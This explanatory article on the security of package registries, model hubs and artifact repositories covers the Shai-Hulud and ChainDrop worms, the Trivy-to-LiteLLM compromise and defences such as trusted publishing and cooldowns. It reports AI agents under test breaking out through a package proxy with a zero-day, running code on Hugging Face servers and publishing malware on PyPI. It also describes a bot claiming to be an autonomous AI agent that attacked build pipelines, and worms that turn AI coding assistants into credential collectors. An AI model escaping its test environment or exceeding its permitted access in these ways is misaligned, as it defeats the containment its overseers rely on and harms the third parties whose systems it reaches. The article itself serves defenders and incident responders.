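# Security of package registries and model hubs against automated attacks

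## What registries and model hubs do, and why attackers want them

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that other programs install and use. Programmers usually download packages for the routine parts of an application instead of writing those parts themselves. They get them from a package registry, a public server where anyone can publish or install packages. Each large registry serves one language or platform: npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, Maven Central for Java, and NuGet for Microsoft's .NET. Model hubs, of which Hugging Face is the best known, do the same for AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. Many organisations also run their own server between their programmers and the public registries. This server, called an artifact repository, package mirror or proxy, holds the organisation's private packages and copies of public ones. JFrog Artifactory is one of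 the most common products of this kind.

The four registries above served 9.8 trillion downloads in 2025, up 67% from the year before, and npm alone accounted for 7.97 trillion, according to Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026). Sonatype runs Maven Central and sells software that screens packages. Most of this traffic is automated. Three cloud providers account for 86% of Maven Central downloads, largely because automated systems on their machines repeatedly rebuild the same software and download every part each time.

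### From the typed command to running code

When a programmer installs a package, the package manager, the program that carries out the installation, looks up the available versions in a registry and picks one. Unless the project fixes an exact version, it takes the newest that fits the project's requirements, so a malicious update can reach machines whose owners changed nothing. The package manager also installs the package's dependencies, which are the other packages it needs in order to work, and then their dependencies, until it has everything. Sonatype puts the average application at around 180 dependencies, of which the programmer may have chosen a dozen by name.

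Inside a company, a request for a package usually goes to the artifact repository first. If the repository has no copy, it fetches the package from the public registry, passes it on and keeps a copy for later requests. This saves traffic and gives the company one place to block a bad package, but a malicious version can stay in the repository after the public registry has deleted it. The repository also holds the company's finished software, and the company's servers fetch new releases from it.

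Having two sources for one set of package names creates a weakness called dependency confusion. An attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's internal one and a very high version number. A package manager that checks both sources then selects the public package because it appears to be the newest. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* describes a campaign of 176 npm packages that worked this way.

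A package's code may run as soon as its files are on the disk. An install script is code that a package runs on the user's machine during installation. Legitimate packages need one, for instance, to compile a component for the machine's processor. By default, npm used to run these scripts for every package in the tree, including indirect dependencies that the user had not chosen. GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns npm, announced the end of that default in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Version 12 followed in July 2026, and according to npm's documentation, an install now silently skips the scripts of any dependency that the project has not approved. Python's installer can also run a package's setup code. A package's ordinary code runs later, when an application loads the package.

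For the user, fetching a model from a hub is much like installing a package. A program names an account and a model, and the hub returns the weights (the numbers that training produced), a description of the model's structure, and sometimes a little code. The files are often several gigabytes. A software library stores them locally and loads the weights into memory. With some file formats, loading runs code, though people tend to think of all these files as data. A dataset can do harm before any user downloads it, because the hub's own servers open and process uploaded datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing servers, as SC Media reported in *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

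### Who may publish, and how a program proves who it is

Anyone can open an account on npm or PyPI, and an unclaimed package name goes to whoever takes it first. npm does not require publishers to prove they have a right to a name, a check Sonatype calls namespace validation. Sonatype gives this as one reason the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group, put 97% of its 800-odd malicious packages of 2025 on npm. Once a name is taken, only accounts its maintainers have authorized can publish new versions. An attacker can therefore upload a new package and hope people install it, or take over an account whose packages already have users.

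A maintainer can log in with a password and confirm with a phone or a security key. A program can't do the second step, so the registry issues it a token, a string that works like a password. The program attaches the token to each request, and the registry handles the request as if the account's owner had made it. Anyone who copies the token can therefore act as the owner, and nothing in the request shows that it was copied.

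What an attacker can do with a stolen token depends on its settings. Some npm tokens skip the second confirmation. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), anyone holding one could create more tokens, change the account's password and change who maintains a package. GitHub planned to remove those powers in early August 2026 and direct publishing around January 2027. On that schedule, an attacker can still use a stolen token of this kind in December 2026 to publish a new version of a package without human approval.

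Many tokens are stored in build pipelines (also called CI/CD), the automated systems that test, build and publish software. Each time a programmer changes the code, the pipeline typically starts a clean machine, downloads the dependencies, runs the tests and publishes the result. To do this, it needs access to the source code, a token for the registry and often credentials for the company's cloud servers. Unless someone has separated the steps, the pipeline runs dependencies written by strangers on the same machine that holds the credentials for publishing the company's own software.

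### Why attackers go after these servers

A single malicious upload can reach many machines without the attacker having to find or approach any of them. SC Media reported that the first wave of the Mini Shai-Hulud malware, in May 2026, compromised more than 170 packages that together represented over 518 million downloads. Far fewer machines must have installed a bad version before its removal, but even a tiny fraction of the packages' users is a lot of victims. An artifact repository gives an attacker similar reach within a company. In SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck pointed out that other systems already accept the released software in it and pull it automatically.

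The downloaded code then runs with the rights of the person or pipeline that started the installation, so the attacker needs no flaw in the operating system. In May 2026, Twinkle, an AI agent that writes on the security researcher Matt Suiche's website, searched the public OSV database of security advisories and found 549 npm entries describing an install script that reads credential files and sends them away. The true number is probably much higher, because Twinkle sorted entries by keyword and all its groups together cover less than 1% of the malicious npm packages on record. Socket, a company that scans packages, writes that almost every npm worm and credential stealer since late 2025 ran at install time.

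That makes npm's new default of blocking install scripts valuable, though attackers had begun using other methods before npm introduced it. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026) summarises a ten-month review by the security firm Intel 471. The review covers the malicious release of the node-ipc package in May 2026, which used no install script and ran when an application loaded the package. Blocking install scripts stops code from running during installation, but code that runs later still has the same rights.

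Those rights matter because they give access to the passwords, cloud keys and publishing tokens that developers keep on their machines, and to more credentials in pipelines. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* describes an examination of 24,000 files that a worm stole in late 2025, about half of them with unique contents. About 23% came from developers' machines and the rest from pipelines and similar systems. More than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked when the researchers checked. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* tied data from the same worm to 1,195 organisations and found cloud and pipeline credentials that were still valid more than 72 hours after the public warning.

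An attacker who finds a working credential on an infected laptop can use it to get into larger systems. This is lateral movement, going from the first system an attacker breaks into to others that it can reach or has credentials for. A laptop that is otherwise of no interest may hold the key to the cloud account that runs the company's products.

Private repositories also attract attackers because of their position in the network. Careful organisations cut their test and build machines off from the internet, but those machines still need packages, so administrators let them connect to an artifact repository that can fetch from outside. The repository is often the only service these machines can reach, and a flaw in it can give an attacker a route to the internet. OpenAI (2026) used this arrangement to test its models' hacking ability until July 2026, when the models got through the package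 proxy using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

An attacker coming from the internet can exploit the same position. Help Net Security's *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (2026) describes a break-in at the European hub of a foundation for open-source cloud software. The attackers exploited a known flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights, which let them alter stored packages and access the credentials the server manages. They got in on August 31, 2026, and OpenInfra Europe noticed on September 15, after the server refused a legitimate user. Anyone who fetched software from the server during those 15 days may have received an altered copy, and OpenInfra Europe could not at first tell how much the attackers had touched.

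### Scanning scripts, worms and AI agents

An automated attacker carries out the steps of an attack without a person directing each one. How much it can do alone varies widely.

A scanning script automates the least of an attack. A person picks a known flaw and writes the request that exploits it, and the script sends that request to one internet address after another and records where it works. The script can't adapt to a server that behaves unexpectedly, but it can try many servers and start quickly. Fastly's *CVE-2026-82329* tracks attempts to exploit the flaw used in the attack on OpenInfra Europe. JFrog made the flaw public on August 28. Fastly, which filters web traffic for its customers, saw no attempts that day and fewer than ten on each of the next two. On August 31 it counted about 75,000, mostly from security services that test their clients' defences. A ready-made exploit was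 published on September 1, and the count passed 171,000 that day and reached about 406,000 on September 2. The attackers at OpenInfra Europe were a day ahead of the public exploit, so an administrator there who waited until Tuesday, September 1, to patch would have been too late.

A worm is malware that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. On a package registry, it runs when somebody installs an infected package, searches the machine for tokens, and uses any publishing token it finds to add itself to the victim's own packages. It then spreads to people who install those packages, so the attacker doesn't have to choose targets. Sonatype dates the first known worm of this kind on npm to September 2025, and it took over more than 500 packages within days. A worm's reach depends on the credentials it finds, and its methods don't change until its author releases a new version.

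Here, an AI agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next. A person gives it a goal and a machine to work on, and the agent works out the steps, which can include finding an unpublished flaw. Two of the incidents in SC Media's roundup began as tests at AI companies. In one, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI and then used credentials from a machine that had installed it. Quick patching defeats a scanning script, but it doesn't protect against a zero-day that an agent has just discovered.

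Expert Insights reports that in February 2026 Socket analysed a worm that changed the settings of AI coding tools on infected machines so that the programmer's own assistant would collect keys and tokens for the worm.

### How many malicious packages there are

Sonatype identified 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, more than 99% of them on npm, bringing its total since 2019 to 1,233,219. Of the 2025 packages, 55.9% were repository abuse, such as mass uploads meant to earn crypto rewards or clicks on spam links. Another 27.5% were merely unwanted, such as empty packages and spam bots. Packages that steal secrets made up 3.9%, or around 17,700 in the year, nearly 50 a day.

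The total also depends heavily on the last quarter. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* logs 394,877 packages for that quarter, about 87% of the annual report's total, and attributes most of the surge to a single automated campaign, IndonesianFoods, which created a new package every seven seconds and passed 100,000. A person with a script can evidently double a registry's stock of malware within days, so year-on-year growth in the raw count is a poor measure of how many people are under attack.

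Twinkle found about 226,000 malicious-package records for npm and PyPI in the OSV database across all years, compared with Sonatype's 1.2 million. The OSV records largely follow the registries' own removals, while Sonatype adds what its own detection finds and includes the unwanted packages. Sonatype also sells a product to protect against these packages. Neither number is wrong, but the lower one is closer to what most readers will understand by malware.

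By the end of June 2026, Sonatype had counted more than 1.8 million malicious packages in total, which implies more new ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. npm supplied 96.6% of the second quarter's new packages. Hugging Face models made up 6.8% of the rest, far behind PyPI and NuGet. PyPI and NuGet had far fewer malicious packages than npm, but together they contained 4,117 that steal secrets in that quarter.

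## The Shai-Hulud worms: malware that publishes itself with stolen tokens

The CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability notice *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016) described the danger of a worm on npm. npm let packages run code on the machines that installed them, and projects accepted newer versions of their dependencies by default, so one malicious author could write a worm that would reach most of the registry. A worm appeared on npm in September 2025, and researchers named it Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

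### The loop

The worm has changed several times since, but its versions share the same loop. The details here come from ChainDrop, the August 2026 version, which researchers have studied most closely.

The loop starts when a developer or build pipeline installs a poisoned package. npm runs the package's install script, which downloads Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and uses it to start the worm. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found the package's own code intact, so the installation finishes without an error and the software still works. On a developer's machine, the worm keeps running in the background, while in a pipeline it stays inside the job, where it can reach the job's credentials.

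Next, the worm searches the files where developers' tools keep npm and GitHub tokens, cloud keys and the logins of AI coding assistants. On GitHub's pipeline machines, it also reads the memory of the program that runs the job, which can hold secrets that aren't stored on disk. Microsoft found that the worm then uses these credentials to log in to cloud accounts and secret stores, where it looks for more. It sends the attacker an encrypted copy of what it finds.

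The worm then checks whether each npm token can publish packages and bypass two-factor authentication. With a suitable token, it queries the registry for every package the account can publish. It downloads the latest version of each, adds itself and an install script, increments the patch version and publishes the package as the newest release. Projects set to accept patch updates automatically download it at their next install, and the worm repeats the process on their machines.

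Likhith (2026), who works for the build-pipeline monitoring company StepSecurity, points out in *ChainDrop npm Worm* that the worm can spread without a server run by the attacker. Blocking the attacker's server may keep the stolen data from arriving, but the worm can still publish itself.

### The two waves of 2025

On September 16, 2025, the news site Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, including several from the security company CrowdStrike. Sonatype later counted more than 500 packages, and Xygeni's *Npm Worms, AI Attacks, and the New Supply Chain Threats* gives about 700 package versions. The worm put the secrets it stole into new public GitHub repositories with "Shai-Hulud" in their names, so anyone who searched for that name could copy the secrets.

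The second wave came on November 24, 2025, with better disguised code. Early reports put it at 459 packages. Techzine then reported that JFrog had found another 181 compromised versions, for a total of more than 1,000. JFrog, in *Shai-Hulud npm supply chain attack* (2025), later counted 796 new malicious packages. They included core libraries from Zapier, PostHog and Postman, whose software many other firms build into their own. IT Pro reported more than 19,000 affected GitHub repositories, with about 1,000 new ones appearing every half hour.

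Those repositories are a poor measure of the number of victims, because the worm can create many in one account. During ChainDrop, Unit 42 found 453 such repositories in five accounts. The stolen data from the second wave, described earlier, gives a better idea of the harm. Many of the npm tokens in it still worked when researchers tested them, so other people could have used them to continue the attack.

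### February to May 2026: hijacked pipelines and public source code

The worm that Socket analysed in February 2026 was either a descendant of Shai-Hulud or an imitation. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 packages whose names resembled those of popular tools. They stole some credentials within seconds, then waited 48 to 96 hours on developers' machines before searching more deeply and starting to spread, so a developer who monitored the machine for only a few hours would have missed most of the attack. The worm skipped the wait in pipelines, whose machines often exist for only a few minutes.

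A variant called Mini Shai-Hulud appeared in April in packages of the business software company SAP. It returned on a larger scale on May 11, and Silva, of the security company Aikido, counted 373 malicious versions across 169 package names. These included 84 versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications.

TanStack said the attackers stole no npm tokens from it. The project used trusted publishing, in which a build pipeline proves its identity to the registry and gets a publishing token valid for minutes, so the project stores no lasting token. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), the attackers poisoned a file cache that TanStack's pipelines shared. This got their code into the release pipeline, where it read the proof of identity from memory and exchanged it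 for a publishing token.

The resulting packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source code and pipeline that produced a package. The Hacker News reports that no earlier npm worm is known to have done this. The attestations were accurate, since TanStack's own pipeline had published the packages, but a user who relied on them to spot malware would have installed the worm.

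The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the day after the TanStack attack, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*. Datadog Security Labs found that the code's author information pointed to TeamPCP, a group also linked to other registry attacks that spring. Since then, anyone has been able to build a variant. Unit 42 placed ChainDrop in the same code family but could not tell whether TeamPCP or someone else was running it.

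SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* traces a further wave on May 19 to a single npm account that maintained 547 packages. The attacker published 637 malicious versions across 314 of them.

### ChainDrop, August 4, 2026

ChainDrop began when an attacker took over the GitHub account of the developer who maintains the data-storage library keyv and several related packages. Likhith suspects the attacker used a stolen GitHub token or a hijacked login session. The attacker added the worm to keyv's source code and created a release, which the project's own pipeline built and published through trusted publishing, again with a valid attestation. One account could both change the code and trigger publication without anyone else's approval.

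The malicious version of keyv went out at 9:35 UTC. Three minutes later, an unrelated publisher's package appeared with the worm inside. StepSecurity's scanner began flagging releases at 9:40. The first public alarm came at 10:17, and npm began removing versions at 10:39, about an hour after the first automatic detection. At about 11:15, npm made keyv's previous version the default again.

By 13:20, Likhith had counted 444 poisoned packages with 2,212 versions. The attacker had published only 11 of the packages, and the worm had published the other 433 with credentials from more than a dozen organisations. ServiceTitan, which makes software for tradespeople, accounted for 141 packages. There were about five versions per package because the worm also republished dozens of old versions of many packages.

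### Counting packages and counting victims

Reports of ChainDrop's size range from 400 packages to more than 1,300, but the highest figure mistakenly counts versions as packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* quotes Aikido's count of 868 packages across 1,381 versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026) correctly reports over 1,300 package versions.

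Aikido's count of 868 packages is also doubtful. HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* gives 434 packages for the same 1,381 versions, exactly half, which suggests that someone counted every package twice. The best estimate is about 450, since the other totals are close to that: over 400 from Microsoft, 444 from Likhith, and 452 with 2,251 versions from the security firm Integrity360. The worm was still publishing while people counted, which is enough to explain the remaining gaps.

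The two billion monthly installs reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) are the usual monthly downloads of all versions of the affected packages, not only the compromised ones. Elastic Security Labs arrives at 1.3 billion, apparently because its sum leaves out file-entry-cache, a package with 557 million downloads a month.

The sum also counts many installations more than once. ESLint, a common tool for checking JavaScript code, depends on file-entry-cache, which depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv. Installing ESLint once can therefore add a download to each of those three packages. Their weekly totals are close, at 148, 150 and 154 million, probably because they mostly count the same installations.

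A machine was exposed only if it also fetched a poisoned version while it was available. The malicious keyv release was the default for about 100 minutes, and people and machines download keyv about 1.5 million times in an average 100 minutes. That is far too high an estimate of the infections, because the release was numbered 6.0.0 and a project that had asked for any version 5 would not have taken it. Many projects also use a lockfile, which fixes the exact versions they have already tested.

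StepSecurity's monitoring gives a rough idea of how many machines the worm reached. Likhith searched about 44,000 pipeline runs of public projects, all from an eight-hour period, for connections to the attacker's server. Excluding StepSecurity's own tests, ten runs had connected, all from Backstage, an open-source tool that companies use to build websites for their developers. The projects in this sample had chosen to install a security monitor, so other projects may have been affected more often.

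Backstage had a lockfile, but its tests create a new application each time and install the newest version of everything, which bypasses the lockfile. Each job held only a GitHub token that expired when the job finished, and Likhith found no sign of stolen credentials.

### September and October 2026

Old versions of the worm still work. In September, four npm packages carried the unchanged May version and got past npm's new malware scan, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*.

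On October 8 an attacker poisoned version 0.5.144 of a package from Tensorlake, a company whose platform runs AI agents in isolated environments. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) links the attack to ChainDrop. Tensorlake's isolated environments did not protect against the attack, because developers install the package on their own machines.

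Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), and npm then removed it. The package has about 12,000 downloads a week, which averages 13 every 11 minutes, and some of those come from scanners that never run the code. keyv would have had about 168,000 downloads in that time. Fast detection can therefore prevent most of the downloads of a small compromised package but still come too late for a very popular one.

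Another worm, testmetest, went unnoticed for much longer. SafeDep found 18 of its packages between October 19 and 25 and at first thought it was only in the attackers' own accounts. JFrog then found it in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, with activity going back to July, as ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports. The worm's files were larger than 12 megabytes, and GitHub's code search does not index files that large. JFrog found them by listing each repository's contents directly.

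The testmetest worm also changed the settings of AI coding assistants and code editors in those repositories, so that opening a project could start the worm without installing anything. ChainDrop did the same. Marinho (2026) warns in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that a security engineer who copies an infected repository to investigate it could start the worm by opening the copy.

### When a worm grows and when it dies out

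Whether a worm spreads or fades depends on how many new machines each infected machine goes on to infect. Consider only machines that hold some kind of npm credential, since the worm can't publish from the others. The number of new infections per infected machine, *R*, is then

*R* = *p* × *k* × *n*

where *p* is the chance that the credential is usable, meaning that it is still valid and can publish without a person's confirmation. *k* is the number of packages it can publish, and *n* is the average number of credential-holding machines that install each poisoned package before the registry removes it.

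The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one credential in five is usable, a usable credential gives access to 20 packages, and each poisoned package reaches an average of 0.5 machines that hold credentials. Then *R* is 0.2 × 20 × 0.5 = 2. Ten infected machines infect 20 more, those infect 40, and the fifth round adds 320. If a round takes ten minutes, the number of new infections per round grows 64-fold in an hour.

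| Defence (toy numbers) | *p* | *k* | *n* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 20 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Half of the usable tokens now need a person's confirmation | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each token reaches 5 packages instead of 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The registry removes packages in a quarter of the time | 0.2 | 20 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Half of the machines wait a day before installing new versions | 0.2 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 |
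| Each factor falls by half | 0.1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The worm dies out when *R* is below 1. An outbreak that starts with ten machines then reaches about 10 ÷ (1 − *R*) in total, which is 20 machines when *R* is 0.5 and 13 when it is 0.25. When *R* is exactly 1, each round infects about as many machines as the last. Because the factors multiply, three partial defences together can lower *R* more than one strong defence.

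Requiring a person to confirm each release lowers *p*, and so does revoking leaked tokens quickly. Trusted publishing lowers it on laptops, which no longer need a publishing token. It helps less in the release pipeline, as TanStack found, because malware running there can request a new token. A publisher can lower *p* further by never installing outside packages in the job that has permission to publish. This is why the worm did not spread from the Backstage runs, where it found nothing to publish with.

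Tokens limited to single packages lower *k*. The account behind the May 19 wave could reach 547 packages. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a worm that republishes itself on npm, RubyGems (the Ruby registry) and PyPI, so a stolen credential may also reach other registries.

Quick removal and blocking install scripts both lower *n*. A cooldown, which stops a machine from installing a package version until it is a set number of hours or days old, also lowers *n*, without having to recognise the malware. A one-day cooldown would have kept out the poisoned keyv release, but it does little against packages that stay up for weeks before anyone notices them.

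Real outbreaks also slow down on their own. Once the worm has poisoned a company's packages, infecting another colleague with rights to the same packages adds no new ones, so *k* shrinks as the worm spreads through the company. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) reported that the May worm appeared to be slowing one day after it began, though removals must have contributed. The formula also uses averages, but most victims may infect nobody while one maintainer with hundreds of popular packages keeps the outbreak going, so protecting a few such accounts matters more than the toy example suggests. Finally, the formula leaves out infections through source code repositories, which continue after npm has removed every bad package.

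### Revoking a token can set off a trap

Marinho, who teaches for the security training organisation SANS, explains that revoking a stolen token at once, as most security teams do, can backfire with ChainDrop. The worm carries a small program that tries the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejects the token, the program runs a command supplied by the attacker and deletes its own traces. It stops checking after 24 hours.

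Marinho could not say what the command does, because the attacker can change it. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Tensorlake version could wipe the victim's home directory. ilSoftware.it describes the same behaviour in some other variants.

Analysts disagree about how often ChainDrop installs this program. Likhith describes the installation as part of the worm's normal activity on GitHub. Microsoft found that it happens only under certain conditions, and Unit 42 found the installer in its sample but no code that would run it. A team dealing with a new infection can't settle this in the first hour, so it makes sense to assume that the program is there.

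Marinho advises disconnecting the infected machine from the network first and leaving it switched on. Disconnecting it keeps the program from receiving GitHub's rejection and also stops the theft. The team should then copy the evidence, remove the program and the worm's other files, and only then revoke the credentials, starting with the npm token because the worm uses it to spread. After that, the team should look for releases and repositories that nobody in the organisation created. Marinho recommends rebuilding pipeline machines from scratch, since checking for known files cannot prove that a machine is clean.

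The drawback is the delay, because the attacker already has copies of the credentials and can use them until someone revokes them. By Marinho's reasoning, the trap can't go off on a machine that stays offline, so a team could disconnect every infected machine, immediately revoke the credentials from a clean computer, and do the cleaning afterwards. This works only if the team knows which machines are infected, and that can take a while to find out when a package is as deep in other software's dependencies as keyv.

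Unit 42 found that restoring a clean version as the default on npm leaves the poisoned one in lockfiles, caches and package mirrors, so a rebuilt machine can install the worm again. Administrators need to remove the bad versions from all three before they reconnect anything.

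## From Trivy to LiteLLM: one stolen credential, several registries

In the spring of 2026, TeamPCP, the group whose name researchers found in the Mini Shai-Hulud source code, used stolen credentials to move from one software project to the next. On March 19, attackers put credential-stealing code into Trivy, a security scanner that many companies run in their build pipelines. Five days later, they published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects applications to AI models, and on March 27 they did the same to a library from the phone-services company Telnyx. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes the method as a cycle in which malware in one programming tool steals the credentials that let the group poison the next.

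### Why steal from a scanner

Trivy is a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities and for passwords left in the code. Xakep's *Взлом Trivy. Как атака на сканер уязвимостей привела к эффекту домино* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of pipelines use it through GitHub.

A scanner has to read almost everything on the machine where it runs, including credentials, so monitoring software is unlikely to raise an alarm when the scanner opens a file full of keys. Many companies also give the scanner a login to the servers that hold their finished software. If the steps of a pipeline share one machine, the scanner can reach the publishing tokens too. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of Endor Labs says TeamPCP deliberately chose security tools because they run where companies keep valuable credentials.

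### The bot that broke in first

Someone had already broken into Trivy's pipeline three weeks earlier. From February 21 to March 2, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw searched public projects for pipelines that an outsider could abuse. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, counts seven targets, including Microsoft and Datadog projects, and the account ran its own code in at least four of them.

GitHub lets anyone propose a change to a public project, and a pipeline can test the proposal before a maintainer has looked at it. Such a test should have no access to the project's secrets, but one of Trivy's pipeline jobs ran outsiders' code with the project's permissions. Xakep reports that an automated checker had flagged this job in November 2025 and that Aqua's developers ignored the warning.

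The bot's proposal triggered the job at 03:28 UTC on February 28. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used a token stolen from the job to change Trivy's code directly. The token belonged to aqua-bot, Aqua's automation account, and gave access to every repository in Aqua's open-source organisation. The attacker made the project private, deleted 178 releases and uploaded a suspicious version of Trivy's code-editor extension to a marketplace.

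The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma accepts this description, while Datadog writes only that the attacker claimed to be an AI agent. The account's behaviour fits the claim. It used five different techniques in ten days and made six attempts against one project over 18 hours before succeeding. But the direct evidence that it was an AI agent is its own description, and a skilled person with good scripts could have done the same things.

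It was also unclear as of May, according to Xakep, whether TeamPCP ran the bot or only used the access it had opened. The bot left a joke on Trivy's front page, telling the maintainers that it had revoked the leaked token and that they were safe, while the March attackers took care to stay unnoticed. This difference is weak evidence for two separate parties.

### Aqua's incomplete rotation

Aqua disclosed the break-in on March 1 and rotated its credentials, which means issuing new ones and cancelling the old. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the rotation was incomplete and that the attacker kept access through credentials that still worked.

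According to Aqua's formal advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), Aqua revoked the credentials over a few days rather than all at once. During those days, the attacker "could have" used a still-valid token to steal the replacements.

Suppose a pipeline holds ten secrets, and an attacker has copied one that lets them run jobs there. The team replaces the other nine on Monday and the tenth on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the attacker runs a job and reads the nine new secrets, which still work after the team has revoked all the old ones. The team can prevent this by revoking all ten before issuing replacements, but then no automated release can go out until the work is finished.

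Aqua has established that its rotation left the attacker with a way in, but it offers the theft of new secrets during the rotation only as a hypothesis. Wiz's *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026) attributes the March attack to credentials that nobody had rotated. The difference matters to other teams because preventing an overlooked credential requires a better inventory, while preventing the theft of a replacement requires changing the order of the rotation steps.

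Aqua again failed to shut the attackers out. On March 22, three days after the main attack, they uploaded two malicious Trivy images to Docker Hub, a registry for container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run). That evening they made internal Aqua repositories public. The uploads used a Docker Hub credential unrelated to the GitHub account. It most likely came from pipeline jobs that the attackers had tried to plant on March 19 to steal such credentials, though Aqua had not confirmed that the jobs succeeded.

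### March 19: old version numbers, new code

At about 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attackers used the aqua-bot account to start Trivy's normal release process. The process built version 0.69.4 containing malware and published it through the usual channels.

They also changed two of Aqua's GitHub Actions, ready-made steps that pipelines fetch from GitHub and run. A pipeline usually requests an Action by its version tag, a label attached to one state of the project's code. Anyone with enough rights in the project can move the label. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on Aqua's scanning Action to malicious code, so even a company that had used the same version for years got the malware on its next build.

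The malware ran before the real scan. Much like the Shai-Hulud worms, it collected credentials from memory and from more than 50 places on disk and sent them to the attackers. If the upload failed and the malware had a suitable GitHub token, it put the stolen data in a new public repository in the victim's account. The scan then ran and produced the expected report.

Pipelines that requested an Action by its commit hash were mostly safe, because the hash is computed from the code and can't be pointed at different code. The exception was pipelines fixed to a version of the scanning Action from before April 2025. That version fetched Aqua's other Action by its tag, which the pipeline's hash didn't fix, so it still brought in the malware.

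The attackers did not move one tag, 0.35.0, and Aqua gives two explanations. One is that GitHub's immutable releases feature, which locks a published version, protected the tag. The other is that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers were building on, so moving it would have drawn attention. Aqua also found that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge next to the poisoned tags, perhaps because the attackers had moved each tag and then locked it. The lock prevented Aqua from restoring the tags under their original names. Aqua now recommends relying on commit hashes alone.

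Aqua sells a commercial version of Trivy, which it builds on separate systems and updates with changes from the free version only after a delay. The company found no sign that the attack had reached the commercial version.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

According to BeyondMachines' *TeamPCP compromises Telnyx Python SDK on PyPI using WAV steganography*, the attackers first used credentials stolen from pipelines that had run Trivy to spread CanisterWorm, a self-publishing worm, across more than 46 npm packages on March 20. On March 23 they poisoned KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx that checks cloud configurations for mistakes.

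LiteLLM was the next target. It lets an application send requests to many AI providers through one interface, so the machines that run it often hold keys for several providers. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, describe in *Security Townhall Updates* how their pipeline exposed its publishing token. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a commercial pipeline service. The PyPI token and the credentials for two container registries were stored there as environment variables, which every program in the environment can read. The security scan downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, got the poisoned one, and ran it in that same environment.

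The attackers bypassed the project's pipeline and uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, then uploaded 1.82.8 soon after. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. In 1.82.8, it also ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM.

The link to Trivy is an inference, but the unfixed Trivy version, the exposed token and the timing make a strong circumstantial case for it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes Trivy was the origin, but also mentions a compromised maintainer account as a possibility. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states the link as fact, presumably based on LiteLLM's own account, because PyPI's records can show which token published a release but not where a thief copied it.

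The poisoned Trivy versions were available on March 19 and again from March 22 to about 01:40 UTC on March 23. If LiteLLM's pipeline fetched one of them then, the attackers had the PyPI token for at least 33 hours before they used it, and perhaps for more than four days. With trusted publishing, there would have been no long-lived token to steal. Aqua had published guidance for Trivy users on March 20, so LiteLLM also had time to replace the token.

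Besides stealing the PyPI token, the attackers used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the malware, deface 15 of the company's repositories and make 70 private ones public, according to *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026). LiteLLM maintains that nobody added malicious code to the main branch of its source.

### Telnyx, and three more targets in April

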